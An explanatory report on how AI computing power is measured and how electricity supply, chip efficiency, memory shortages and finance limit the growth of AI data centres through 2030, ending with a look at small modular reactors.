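# Energy, quantum computing and nanotechnology as sources of computing power for AI

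## How AI compute is measured and what makes it grow

Compute is the amount of calculation that an AI system uses or has available. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants consist of billions of stored numbers, and both building a model and getting an answer from it require multiplying and adding those numbers repeatedly. Specialised chips do this arithmetic in data centres, which draw their electricity from power stations. The supply of compute therefore depends on heavy industry as well as software, and researchers in several other fields hope to increase it. Energy research, from new reactors to cheaper storage, could supply more electricity. Quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of atoms, ions or circuits, could solve certain problems in far fewer steps. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, could yield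 better chips or better ways of making them. Estimating how much any such advance would help AI requires a few units and one short formula.

### Operations, chips and watts

Most public figures on AI compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres. The basic unit is the operation, a single multiplication or addition. An operation on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of them a machine does each second. The two are often confused. The size of a job is measured in FLOP, and dividing it by the machine's speed in FLOP/s gives the time the job takes.

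AI companies use compute to train models and to run them. In training, a model's numbers change gradually as the model processes vast amounts of text and other data. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent leading model takes about 10^26 operations. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer, roughly 10^14 for one chatbot response. But about a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so inference takes a lot of compute in total. In 2025 ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, divided its compute about evenly between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

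AI chips differ widely in speed, so computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than in number of chips. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. One H100e is 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet gives double that number, a speed the chip reaches only when it can skip zeros that follow a set pattern in the data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves the data sheet's figure on the understanding that most of the largest training runs don't use this shortcut. An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in 8 bits. Narrower formats are less precise but faster, and a chip typically does about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e under the conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

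All of this is theoretical performance. In practice, chips sit idle while waiting for data from memory or other chips, and machines break down. Utilisation is the share of theoretical performance that a real workload achieves.

Power is the rate at which energy is used, and one watt is one joule per second. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW) for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. A data centre's power capacity is the most it can draw at any moment. Published capacities may refer to IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or total facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Total facility power is 20–50% higher than IT power at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. Average consumption is lower than either figure, typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

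### From watts to operations

The accounting fits on one line:

operations done = watts × operations per joule × utilisation × seconds

Since a watt is a joule per second, multiplying the first two terms gives operations per second. That product cannot exceed the number of chips times the rated speed of each. A building with enough power for two million chips but only one million installed can do only the work of one million.

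"Watts" here means power capacity, and "operations per joule" means the chips' theoretical maximum at that capacity. Utilisation accounts for the whole difference between that maximum and what the chips actually perform. Multiplying by the 60–80% average draw as well would count idle chips twice, because utilisation already includes the operations lost while they are idle. The lower draw reduces the electricity bill but doesn't reduce the operation count any further.

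Energy research increases the power available for computing, which helps only where chips are waiting for electricity. Nanotechnology could help in two ways. Better components could perform more operations per joule, within physical limits, and better manufacturing could increase chip output, raising the limit that chip supply places on total compute. A more efficient design adds no compute until factories have produced the hardware in quantity and operators have installed it.

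A quantum algorithm changes none of the four terms. What it would cut is the number of operations that a task needs, and the benefit appears one step later:

tasks done = operations done ÷ operations per task

The compute gained from a quantum computer is harder to estimate than the compute gained from a power station, because it depends on which calculations a company runs. Suppose a quantum computer cut the computing needed for one kind of calculation to a thousandth of its former amount. A company that never does that calculation would gain nothing, while one that uses a tenth of its compute on it would free just under a tenth of its chips, about the same gain as making its data centres 11% larger.

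### One site, worked through

Amazon operates a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that sixteen buildings there held 686,000 H100e between March and October 2026, with 910 megawatts (MW) of IT power and a capital cost of $34.5 billion. Adding 20% for cooling and losses, Epoch AI's default for companies like Amazon, brings the site's total power to about 1.09 GW. The calculation below is for a hundred days at 40% utilisation.

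- Paper speed: 686,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 1.36 × 10^21 operations per second.
- Operations per joule: 1.36 × 10^21 ÷ 1.09 × 10^9 watts ≈ 1.24 × 10^12.
- Time: 100 days = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds.
- Operations done: 1.09 × 10^9 × 1.24 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.7 × 10^27, or about 5 × 10^27.
- Energy, at most: 1.09 GW × 2,400 hours ≈ 2.6 TWh.

The 40% figure is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it, so at 30% the site would do about 3.5 × 10^27 operations. The energy figure is an upper bound. If the site draws 60–80% of its capacity on average, it uses between 1.6 and 2.1 TWh. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The hardware estimate for this site has better support than most, because the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were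 running in Indiana, which fits the seven buildings that Epoch AI then counted as operational.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and lists this as the largest known training run. The 5 × 10^27 operations that New Carlisle could perform in a hundred days are about ten times that amount, or five times if xAI trained in 16-bit arithmetic. It does not follow that Anthropic is training a model of that size there. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that a data centre's owner can divide it among many workloads and users instead of using all of it for a single training run.

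The same calculation greatly overestimates inference output if it keeps the 40%. At 10^14 operations per response, the site could in theory produce 47 trillion chatbot responses in its hundred days. But Ostrovsky also estimates that a response from a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, so 2.6 TWh would cover only a little over 4 trillion. Since 0.6 watt-hours is 2,160 joules, the chatbot gets about 5 × 10^10 operations from each joule, less than 4% of New Carlisle's theoretical figure. Part of the gap arises because the 0.6 watt-hours include some of the energy used to develop the model, and because both inputs are round numbers. Still, the development share would have to be very large to bring the result anywhere near 40%. When a model writes text one piece at a time, the chips spend much of their time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and faster arithmetic does little to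 help.

The amount of compute per gigawatt also varies. New Carlisle has grown since October to 818,000 H100e on 1,037 MW of IT power. The largest site in Epoch AI's database, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 MW. Colossus 2 has 80% more compute with only 20% more power, mainly because New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips deliver less compute per watt than Nvidia's recent chips. Amazon's next generation narrows the gap. Epoch AI expects an expansion at New Carlisle by early 2028 and assumes it will use Trainium3. The expansion would add about 1,050 H100e per megawatt, compared with 750 in the first sixteen buildings. Estimating compute from an announced number of gigawatts therefore requires knowing or guessing which chips the site will use.

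### Why forecasters count it

Epoch AI describes compute as essential both for large training runs and for the experiments that lead to further progress. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run made up less than a quarter of research and development spending on compute at each of three developers, OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on trials, failed approaches and models that were never released.

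Compute is also a practical measure because outsiders can see much of its growth in advance. A gigawatt data centre requires cleared land, permits for backup generators and rows of cooling units that are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI bases its estimates on such evidence, and its database extends two or three years ahead. Few other inputs to AI can be forecast this way, and research ideas can stay hidden until they are published. Compute is still an incomplete guide to AI progress, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

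The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four to six). The world's supply of chips has grown more slowly, so the largest runs have taken a growing share of it. That share can keep rising for a while, though not indefinitely, because the leading developers still use only a minority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* concludes that continued scaling would require the overall buildout to speed up, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

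### How fast the supply is growing

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips, the factor was about six. Growth may have slowed slightly more since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, would produce a similar pattern in the data.

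Some of this growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the operations per joule of leading chips double about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. The rest has to come from electricity, because compute is power times efficiency and the growth rates of the two multiply:

growth in power = 2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times a year

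At that pace, the power that each quarter's new chips need doubles about every fourteen months. Compute is power multiplied by efficiency, so their shares of its growth are best measured in logarithms. On that basis, power accounts for nearly two-thirds of the growth and efficiency for a little over one-third.

Power capacity for AI had reached about 30 GW worldwide by the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimated this by adding up the rated power of every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold, then multiplying by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. Actual consumption was lower, because the estimate assumes that all the chips run at full power at once. The estimate is reasonably consistent with a separate tally in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which put the world's cumulative stock at more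 than 15 million H100e. Dividing the 30 GW by that stock gives about 2 kW per H100e. New Carlisle needs 1.6 kW, and a stock that includes older chips would be expected to need somewhat more.

Dividing 2.5 by 1.4 is crude because the two numbers measure different things. The 1.4 dates from October 2024 and covers the best chips working in 16-bit formats, while the 2.5 covers everything sold, in 8-bit operations. Two other series allow growth in compute to be compared with growth in power. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months by compute, according to Epoch AI, and every ten months by IT power, according to its *AI energy use*. OpenAI, the only leading developer to have published its power capacity over time, went from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, while its compute grew about seventeenfold by Epoch AI's estimate.

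| Series | Compute, growth per year | Power, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.8× (derived) | 1.4× (2024 trend) |
| Largest single site, since 2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× | 1.4× (derived) |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1× | 3.1× | 1.3× (derived) |

The agreement in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI calculates OpenAI's compute from its power and the specifications of the chips it probably rents, and often does the same for individual sites. Much of the efficiency figure therefore comes from the specifications used in the calculation. Those specifications also allow a more direct check. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an installed H100 uses 1,453 watts of IT power. Its successor in the Blackwell generation, the GB200, uses 2,090 watts and does the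 work of 2.53 H100s, which makes it about 1.76 times as efficient. Nvidia began selling the H100 in the third quarter of 2022 and Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so efficiency improved by about 1.3 times a year. Using 1.3 instead of 1.4 raises the calculated growth in power from 1.8 to 1.9.

The figure of 2.5 times a year describes growth in each quarter's additions. The total installed stock has grown faster, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 according to an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, partly because the boom of 2023 started from a small base. If additions keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock will slow towards the same rate, and projections based on the older 3.3 figure will be too high. Chips are also sold before they enter service. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters service between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records its sale. A shortage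 of finished buildings or grid connections would lengthen this delay without affecting the sales figures. Epoch AI's count of chips sold makes no explicit deduction for retired chips, which matters little while the stock is growing this quickly but would matter more if growth slowed.

The division also leaves out utilisation and everything about a chip except its speed at arithmetic. These omissions matter a lot for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. The agent figure is based on a new index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Growth in H100e can therefore understate growth in the supply of useful AI work, even when the chip count is accurate.

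The uncertainty is narrower for electricity. The division gives growth of 1.8 or 1.9 times a year in the power that new chips need, and Ostrovsky, looking at data centres instead of chip sales, finds that their power requirements have roughly doubled every year. Power companies, chip factories and investors all have to keep up with that pace, and it is not obvious that electricity is the limit AI developers will hit first.

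## How to estimate the electricity available to AI by 2030

If power for AI data centres kept doubling every year, the 30 GW in place at the end of 2025 would become 960 GW by the end of 2030, twice the average output of all power stations in the United States. Growth will therefore slow before 2030, and forecasting requires estimating when and by how much.

The world as a whole has enough electricity. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports a forecast by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, that consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, IEA (2026) expects electricity use by data centres of all kinds to rise from 485 to 950 TWh over the same period, which accounts for less than 9% of the global increase. The difficulty is local, because a data centre takes one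 or two years to build, while the power lines and power stations that supply it often take much longer.

### Counting the gigawatts

Even the starting figure is uncertain. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) is a forecast by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the power industry. It started from an estimated 5 GW of AI capacity in the United States and assumed that the country would keep half of the world total. Epoch AI later used chip sales to calculate a world total of 30 GW, half of which is 15 GW. A few months of growth can explain only part of the gap between 5 and 15 GW, so the rest must come from differences in method.

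The next step is to count the sites under construction. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories", data centres designed for AI, with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Some of these sites already run in part, so adding the full 50 GW to the existing 30 GW would count some capacity twice. Projects also run late. OpenAI's Stargate programme plans more than 9 GW by 2029, but Epoch AI found only 0.3 GW operating in April 2026, with six more US sites under active construction. According to *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026), Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of data centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year timelines that developers count on. A year's delay greatly affects a forecast for 2027 but has less effect on one for 2030, because many of the late sites will have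 opened by then.

Grid connection queues, the lists of projects that have asked a grid operator for a connection, are much weaker evidence. In Texas, the queue of large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, while the state's record demand is 85 GW. In the UK, the Institution of Engineering and Technology reports that 140 proposed data centres would together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. A developer can apply in several places and build in only one. The IEA warns that only a limited and uncertain share of such projects will go ahead, so an application deserves little weight until the applicant has paid a large deposit, ordered equipment or cleared land.

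Critics of the boom warned in 2025 that many proposed data centres would never open and that some of those that did would fail. The first prediction has held up well. Shares in Fermi, a startup planning a huge gas-powered campus in Texas, fell 34% in one day in December 2025 after a prospective tenant ended a deal to help fund construction, according to Latitude Media. There is less sign that data centres are failing after they open. The IEA estimates that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, so use can grow very quickly even if most proposed data centres are never built.

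Some developers avoid the queue by generating power on site. They plan more than 100 GW of gas-fired capacity worldwide, nearly all of it in the United States. The IEA tracked 50 GW of these plans by satellite. Nearly 90% of that capacity had not started construction in February 2025, and 75% still had not a year later. The completed share stayed at about 5%. The agency expects 15–27 GW by 2030, at most about a quarter of what developers have planned. Allowing for spare units, that would supply 9–20 GW of data centre demand. Most of it would power sites that a careful count already includes, so adding it separately would count most of it twice.

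The last item is flexible load, meaning demand that can switch off when the grid is under strain. US power stations had a total capacity of about 1,200 GW in 2023 but produced 477 GW on average. Much of the difference is unusable at any given moment, because solar panels need daylight and plants need maintenance. But some plants and lines stand idle except in the hottest and coldest hours of the year. A data centre that shuts down or runs on batteries in those hours can use these plants and lines the rest of the time, and switching off for 100 hours a year reduces its operating time by only 1.1%. The IEA recommends "non-firm" connections, which let the grid operator cut the supply at peaks in return for connecting the customer sooner. They mainly bring forward sites that developers were going to build anyway.

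A bottom-up count needs to be checked against a top-down estimate. In the IEA's central case, AI-focused data centres use 465 TWh in 2030, an average of 53 GW. The capacity they need depends on what share of it they use on average. If they use 60–80%, the range Epoch AI gives for AI sites, they need 66–88 GW. If they use 40–50%, the range experts gave Epoch AI in 2024 for data centres in general, they need 106–133 GW.

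The IEA's own shipment figures support the higher estimates. In its central case, the industry adds around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling. If additions averaged that much over five years and cooling added 20%, the new servers would need 120 GW. Some would replace old servers and use their power supply, so the world's total would be between 120 and 150 GW.

A reasonable range for AI's power capacity at the end of 2030 is therefore 70 to 150 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI also concluded that more than 100 GW was plausible. The midpoint of 110 GW would mean growth of about 30% a year from 2025, a sharp slowdown from doubling. Anthropic said in 2025 that the US AI sector alone would need at least 50 GW by 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the lower half of the range.

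### Time to power

Time to power is the delay between deciding to build a data centre and having electricity at the site. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from a Washington think tank, calls a similar measure "speed-to-power" and treats it as the main principle for understanding where data centres go. The IEA gives these waits for the main steps:

| Step | Wait |
|---|---|
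| Building the data centre | 1–2 years |
| Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply | 2–3 years on average |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years, sometimes more |
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |

Many of these waits overlap. A developer can order transformers while a permit application is pending, so time to power is closer to the longest wait than to the sum. Shortening any other overlapping step does not bring power sooner. Two companies with equally good sites can also face very different delays if only one of them reserved its turbines in 2023.

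The wait for gas turbines comes from a jump in orders. US buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025, just over 40% of the world market, so total orders were roughly 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make 50–60 GW a year, and they are expanding cautiously after a long period of weak sales. GE Vernova plans to reach 24 GW a year by 2028, and Siemens Energy plans to reach 30 GW between 2028 and 2030. The extra turbines will still need installing, so much of the benefit will arrive after 2030. Gas engines, the main alternative, are also scarce, according to *The Great Power Up* by the US law firm Foley & Lardner.

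Permits and local opposition are harder to quantify. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion. Arshad reports that in November 2026 voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Electricity bills are part of the reason for the opposition. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that in 2025 data centres paid 38% of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth on four US grids, or $3.12 billion of $8.25 billion. They also estimated that data centres had raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. Some states now require large data centres to bring their own power, which protects other customers but leaves more developers waiting for turbines.

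Temporary equipment can get a site running sooner. Developers of a data centre in Tennessee installed more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries became available.

### What developers can buy now

Gas is the usual choice for a site that needs power before 2030. *The Rise of AI*, from the US think tank National Center for Energy Analytics, predicts that gas turbines and engines will dominate over the next two to five years, and that new reactors and long-distance transmission lines will be feasible in five to ten. Given the IEA's five-year wait for turbines, a buyer who isn't already in the queue would get gas power only at the end of that first period.

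The IEA puts the capital cost of gas turbines at between $1,450 per kilowatt for 300 MW units and $2,500 for 50 MW units. A data centre without a grid connection also needs spare turbines, because a single turbine is available for only 85–95% of the year and data centres aim for at least 99.999%. A 1 GW site therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. Some sites will also need stored fuel in case the one pipeline that feeds all the turbines fails.

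AI work also puts unusual strain on generators. When thousands of chips start or stop a training step together, demand rises or falls suddenly. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes repeated swings of more than half the rated server load within a second. Demand from one block of a training centre rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A running gas turbine derived from an aircraft engine changes its output by about half its capacity per minute, so batteries have to cover the difference.

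All this makes on-site gas expensive to run. With turbines available 85% of the time, the IEA estimates $180–220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, compared with as little as $60 for large industrial customers on the grid in Texas and Louisiana. In Europe, where gas costs about three times as much, the estimate is $190–300.

Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine queue. A panel in Texas produces about 20% of its rated output averaged over the year, so supplying 1 GW around the clock takes about 5 GW of panels, plus about 18 GWh of batteries to get through the night. At assumed round-number prices of $1 per watt for installed panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the total is $8.6 billion. The site would still need gas or a grid connection for long cloudy spells. Meeting most of the demand without that backup is much cheaper than meeting all of it. The IEA found that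 a mix of wind, solar and batteries could match up to 80% of a data centre's demand hour by hour at about the cost of buying the same energy on an annual basis.

Texas shows how quickly solar can grow. According to the magazine Works in Progress, the maximum solar output on the state's main grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. In 2020, electricity at 1 pm was worth 93% as much as in the most expensive hour, but in 2025 it was worth only 39% as much. A data centre with batteries can store this cheap midday power for the evening. The main risk is the supply chain, since China has about 99% of the manufacturing capacity for the type of lithium battery that most grid storage uses.

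Existing nuclear plants offer steady power, but they are limited in number. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy about 835 MW from the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which the owner is aiming to complete in 2027. Operators can also modify a running reactor to produce more, which is called an uprate. Restarts and uprates add electricity to the grid, but a contract for the existing output of a running plant, such as Amazon's for up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, leaves other customers needing replacement power. The IEA expects nuclear generation for data centres to rise from 75 TWh in 2025 to nearly 120 TWh in 2030, which is an increase of about 5 GW in average power. Little of that increase can come from new small reactors, since the first of those should start up only around 2030.

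### Is electricity the tightest limit?

CSIS argued in March 2025 that electricity constrained US computing capacity more than chips or data did, and reports published in November 2026 support this view. Morales reports that, according to the IEA, power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centres. Arshad cites the insurance broker Howden, which calculated that power to US data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and grid capacity by 2%. Data centres took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. Howden estimates that to keep to that share until 2030, they would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid, which it considers unlikely.

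The difference between the two growth rates doesn't establish that there will be a shortage, because the grid is so much larger than data centres' demand. Data centres' 5% share of 1,200 GW is 60 GW. Growth of 19% a year would add 83 GW to that by 2030, while growth of 2% a year would add 125 GW to the grid. A shortage is still possible, because other customers will want part of the new capacity and much of it will be solar. The 110 GW figure also depends on growth faster than 19%. If it is 58% of the total, data centres would need 190 GW in 2030, which requires growth of about 26% a year. There is no physical reason for their share of the grid to stay at 5%.

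Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Generators cost far less per GW than AI data centres, which supports their argument. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic buys US$3.4B in generators for AI data centers*, reports that Anthropic has committed $3.4 billion to 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators, including engineering and construction, or $2 billion per GW. Epoch AI estimates that the first sixteen buildings at New Carlisle cost about $32 billion per GW, and the IEA puts leading AI data centres at $40–50 billion per GW.

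Comparing $2 per watt for generators with $32 per watt for the site understates the cost of generation, because a site that relies on its own generators needs spares. Installing 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators for each gigawatt of demand costs $2.6–3.4 billion, or 8–11% of the cost of the site. Doubling the price of those generators would add only about a tenth to the cost of the whole project. The IEA puts all energy equipment, including grid connections and backup supplies, at 20% of data centre investment.

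Even with fuel and upkeep included, expensive power costs a developer much less than idle chips. A 1 GW site running at 70% of capacity uses 6.1 TWh a year, so paying $180–220 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 would add $0.7–1.0 billion a year. Writing off $32 billion of chips over five years costs $6.4 billion a year. A developer whose chips are ready would therefore lose more from one year without power than from paying the higher price for six years. Developers can delay buying the chips, but then they lose the revenue instead.

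AI companies can afford almost any plausible price for electricity, so they can outbid other buyers for turbines. This matters because data centres are still a fairly small buyer, with only about 10% of the turbines that US customers ordered in 2025 clearly meant to power them directly. But paying more won't get a turbine this year from a factory that is already full, train power engineers quickly, or finish a transmission line before the landowners along the route have had their hearings. It may even make local opposition worse if residents think a rich company is pushing up their bills.

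In early 2026, memory looked like a tighter limit on AI data centres than electricity. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as they can process it. The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. If a lack of electricity had been holding back the whole industry, buyers would have needed less memory and inventories should have grown. Some companies may have been hoarding memory, which would weaken this inference, but hoarding alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold price rise.

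Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, or around 30 GW of data centre capacity once cooling is included. Doubling AI's capacity again in both 2026 and 2027 would require adding 30 GW in the first year and 60 GW in the second, so the memory shortage would end the doubling in 2027 even if electricity were unlimited. New memory factories take about two years to start operating. Once they open, turbines and grid connections are likely to limit growth more than memory does.

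Finance could run short at about the same point. The IEA's forecast implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. At $32–50 billion per GW, that would pay for 78 to 122 GW, though some of the money will go to data centres that don't do AI. The largest data centre companies plan to spend $715 billion in 2026. This will use almost all the cash their operations generate, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders, who have become more cautious since late 2025.

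Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there took the energy supply for granted (Fortune, 2025). Yet AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put China's share of world AI compute at only about 15%. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Plentiful electricity lets these companies run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for having too few. Chinese officials have also warned against overinvestment, and developers have cancelled many projects.

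Electricity supply therefore determines where data centres are built and when many of them open, especially in the United States. There is weaker evidence that it determines how much capacity is built worldwide, at least until the memory shortage eases.

### How much power one training run could use

The largest training runs raise a separate problem because they have usually needed a lot of power in one place. In 2024 Epoch AI published a study of whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips that needed 27 MW of power capacity. If the trend continued, the largest run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together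 these changes would cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or about 6 GW.

Epoch AI then estimated how much power a single developer could get. It projected that US data centres would grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives 8 GW spread over several sites, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 45 GW. A single campus could plausibly reach 1 to 5 GW. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing.

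Two years later, the study's estimate of total supply looks too cautious. If the United States had half of the world's 30 GW at the end of 2025, it was halfway to the 2030 figure after two of the seven years. The study's order of constraints has held up less well, since memory became scarce worldwide while data centres could still get power. However, the study did identify high-bandwidth memory as one of the two bottlenecks in chip production.

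The forecast that EPRI and Epoch AI published in August 2025 gives 4 to 16 GW for the largest run in 2030. It divides the growth in training compute, four to five times a year, by the growth in efficiency and in the length of runs. With middling values:

growth in power = 4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 2.8 times a year

The published range is 2.2 to 2.9, and its lower end matches the historical trend. The upper end reflects the possibility that developers will want results sooner and use more chips at once instead of training for longer. An earlier extrapolation by Epoch AI falls inside the range. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* covered Epoch AI's estimate that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion in June 2030.

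The lower end of the forecast now looks within reach. In 2025 Epoch AI listed xAI's Colossus as the AI supercomputer with the highest power demand, at 280 MW. Its successor, Colossus 2, has 1,246 MW of IT power. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 4 GW in 2028 and 16 GW around the start of 2030. Reaching 16 GW by then is doubtful because, at $32 billion per GW, the site would cost about $510 billion, more than two-thirds of what all the largest data centre companies plan to spend in 2026. Growth in the size of sites is also better documented than growth in the size of training runs, since the largest known run still dates from July 2025.

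A developer that can't get enough power in one place can train a model across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a method in which every site keeps a full copy of the model and receives a share of each batch of training data in proportion to its computing capacity. Each site uses its share to calculate how the model's numbers should change, a result called a gradient. The sites exchange and combine their gradients, then apply the same update to every copy before the next batch. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart.

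Epoch AI examined a 10 GW training run split across about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would need a little over 0.8 GW, less than New Carlisle already has. The sites would need very fast links, because gradients for the whole model cross them after every batch, but the 2024 study estimated that connections in line with existing trends could support runs of at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI still expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they rely on this method. If they do use it, the power available at any one site will matter less than the total a company can obtain across several grids.

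## How to judge energy technologies still in development

The estimate of 70 to 150 GW for 2030 rests mostly on equipment that developers can already order, even if they wait years for delivery. AI companies have also signed contracts for electricity from small reactors, deep hot rock and fusion, and some want to put the data centres themselves into orbit. An announcement of this kind usually gives a capacity and a year, so it can look as solid as an order for gas turbines. Five questions help to tell how solid it is:

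1. Has anyone shown the physics, in an experiment or an earlier machine?
2. Has a full plant run for months, including the pumps, fuel supply and everything else that uses power?
3. What did the first unit cost per watt of output left over for customers?
4. How fast can builders copy it, given the factories, fuel and licences it needs?
5. How many gigawatts could reach data centres by 2030, 2035 and 2040?

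The order of the questions matters because if nobody has run a full plant, its cost is only a design target, and a production schedule based on that cost is even less reliable. It also helps to record whether each answer describes something that has happened or something a company plans, and whether the company met its earlier target dates.

### Small modular reactors

A small modular reactor (SMR) produces up to about 300 MW, roughly a third as much as a conventional reactor, and its makers hope to build most of it in a factory. The physics of fission has been settled since 1942, and full SMR plants have already run. Russia has operated a floating plant with two 35 MW reactors since 2020, and China's Shidao Bay plant, which produces about 200 MW, entered commercial operation in December 2023. Shidao Bay took eleven years to build, so it provides little evidence that more plants like it can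 be built quickly.

According to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026), the US government aimed to have at least three much smaller test reactors reach criticality by 4 July 2026, meaning that their chain reactions would sustain themselves. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Antares Nuclear had done this on 4 June, and Valar Atomics followed two weeks later. The third company to do so, Deployable Energy, was in a sister programme, so American Nuclear Society's *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* judges that the government met the intent of its order, though perhaps not its exact terms.

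Antares and Valar both ran their tests at "zero power", meaning the reactors produced almost no heat. Such a test checks the fuel and the core design, but the turbine, the cooling system and months of steady operation must still be tested. PBS News (2026) reported that the Antares reactor could lead to electricity within a few years. According to TechSpot, the think tank Third Way called the programme "an unhelpful diversion" from large reactors. TechSpot also quotes a critic who sees the lack of financing as probably the biggest obstacle.

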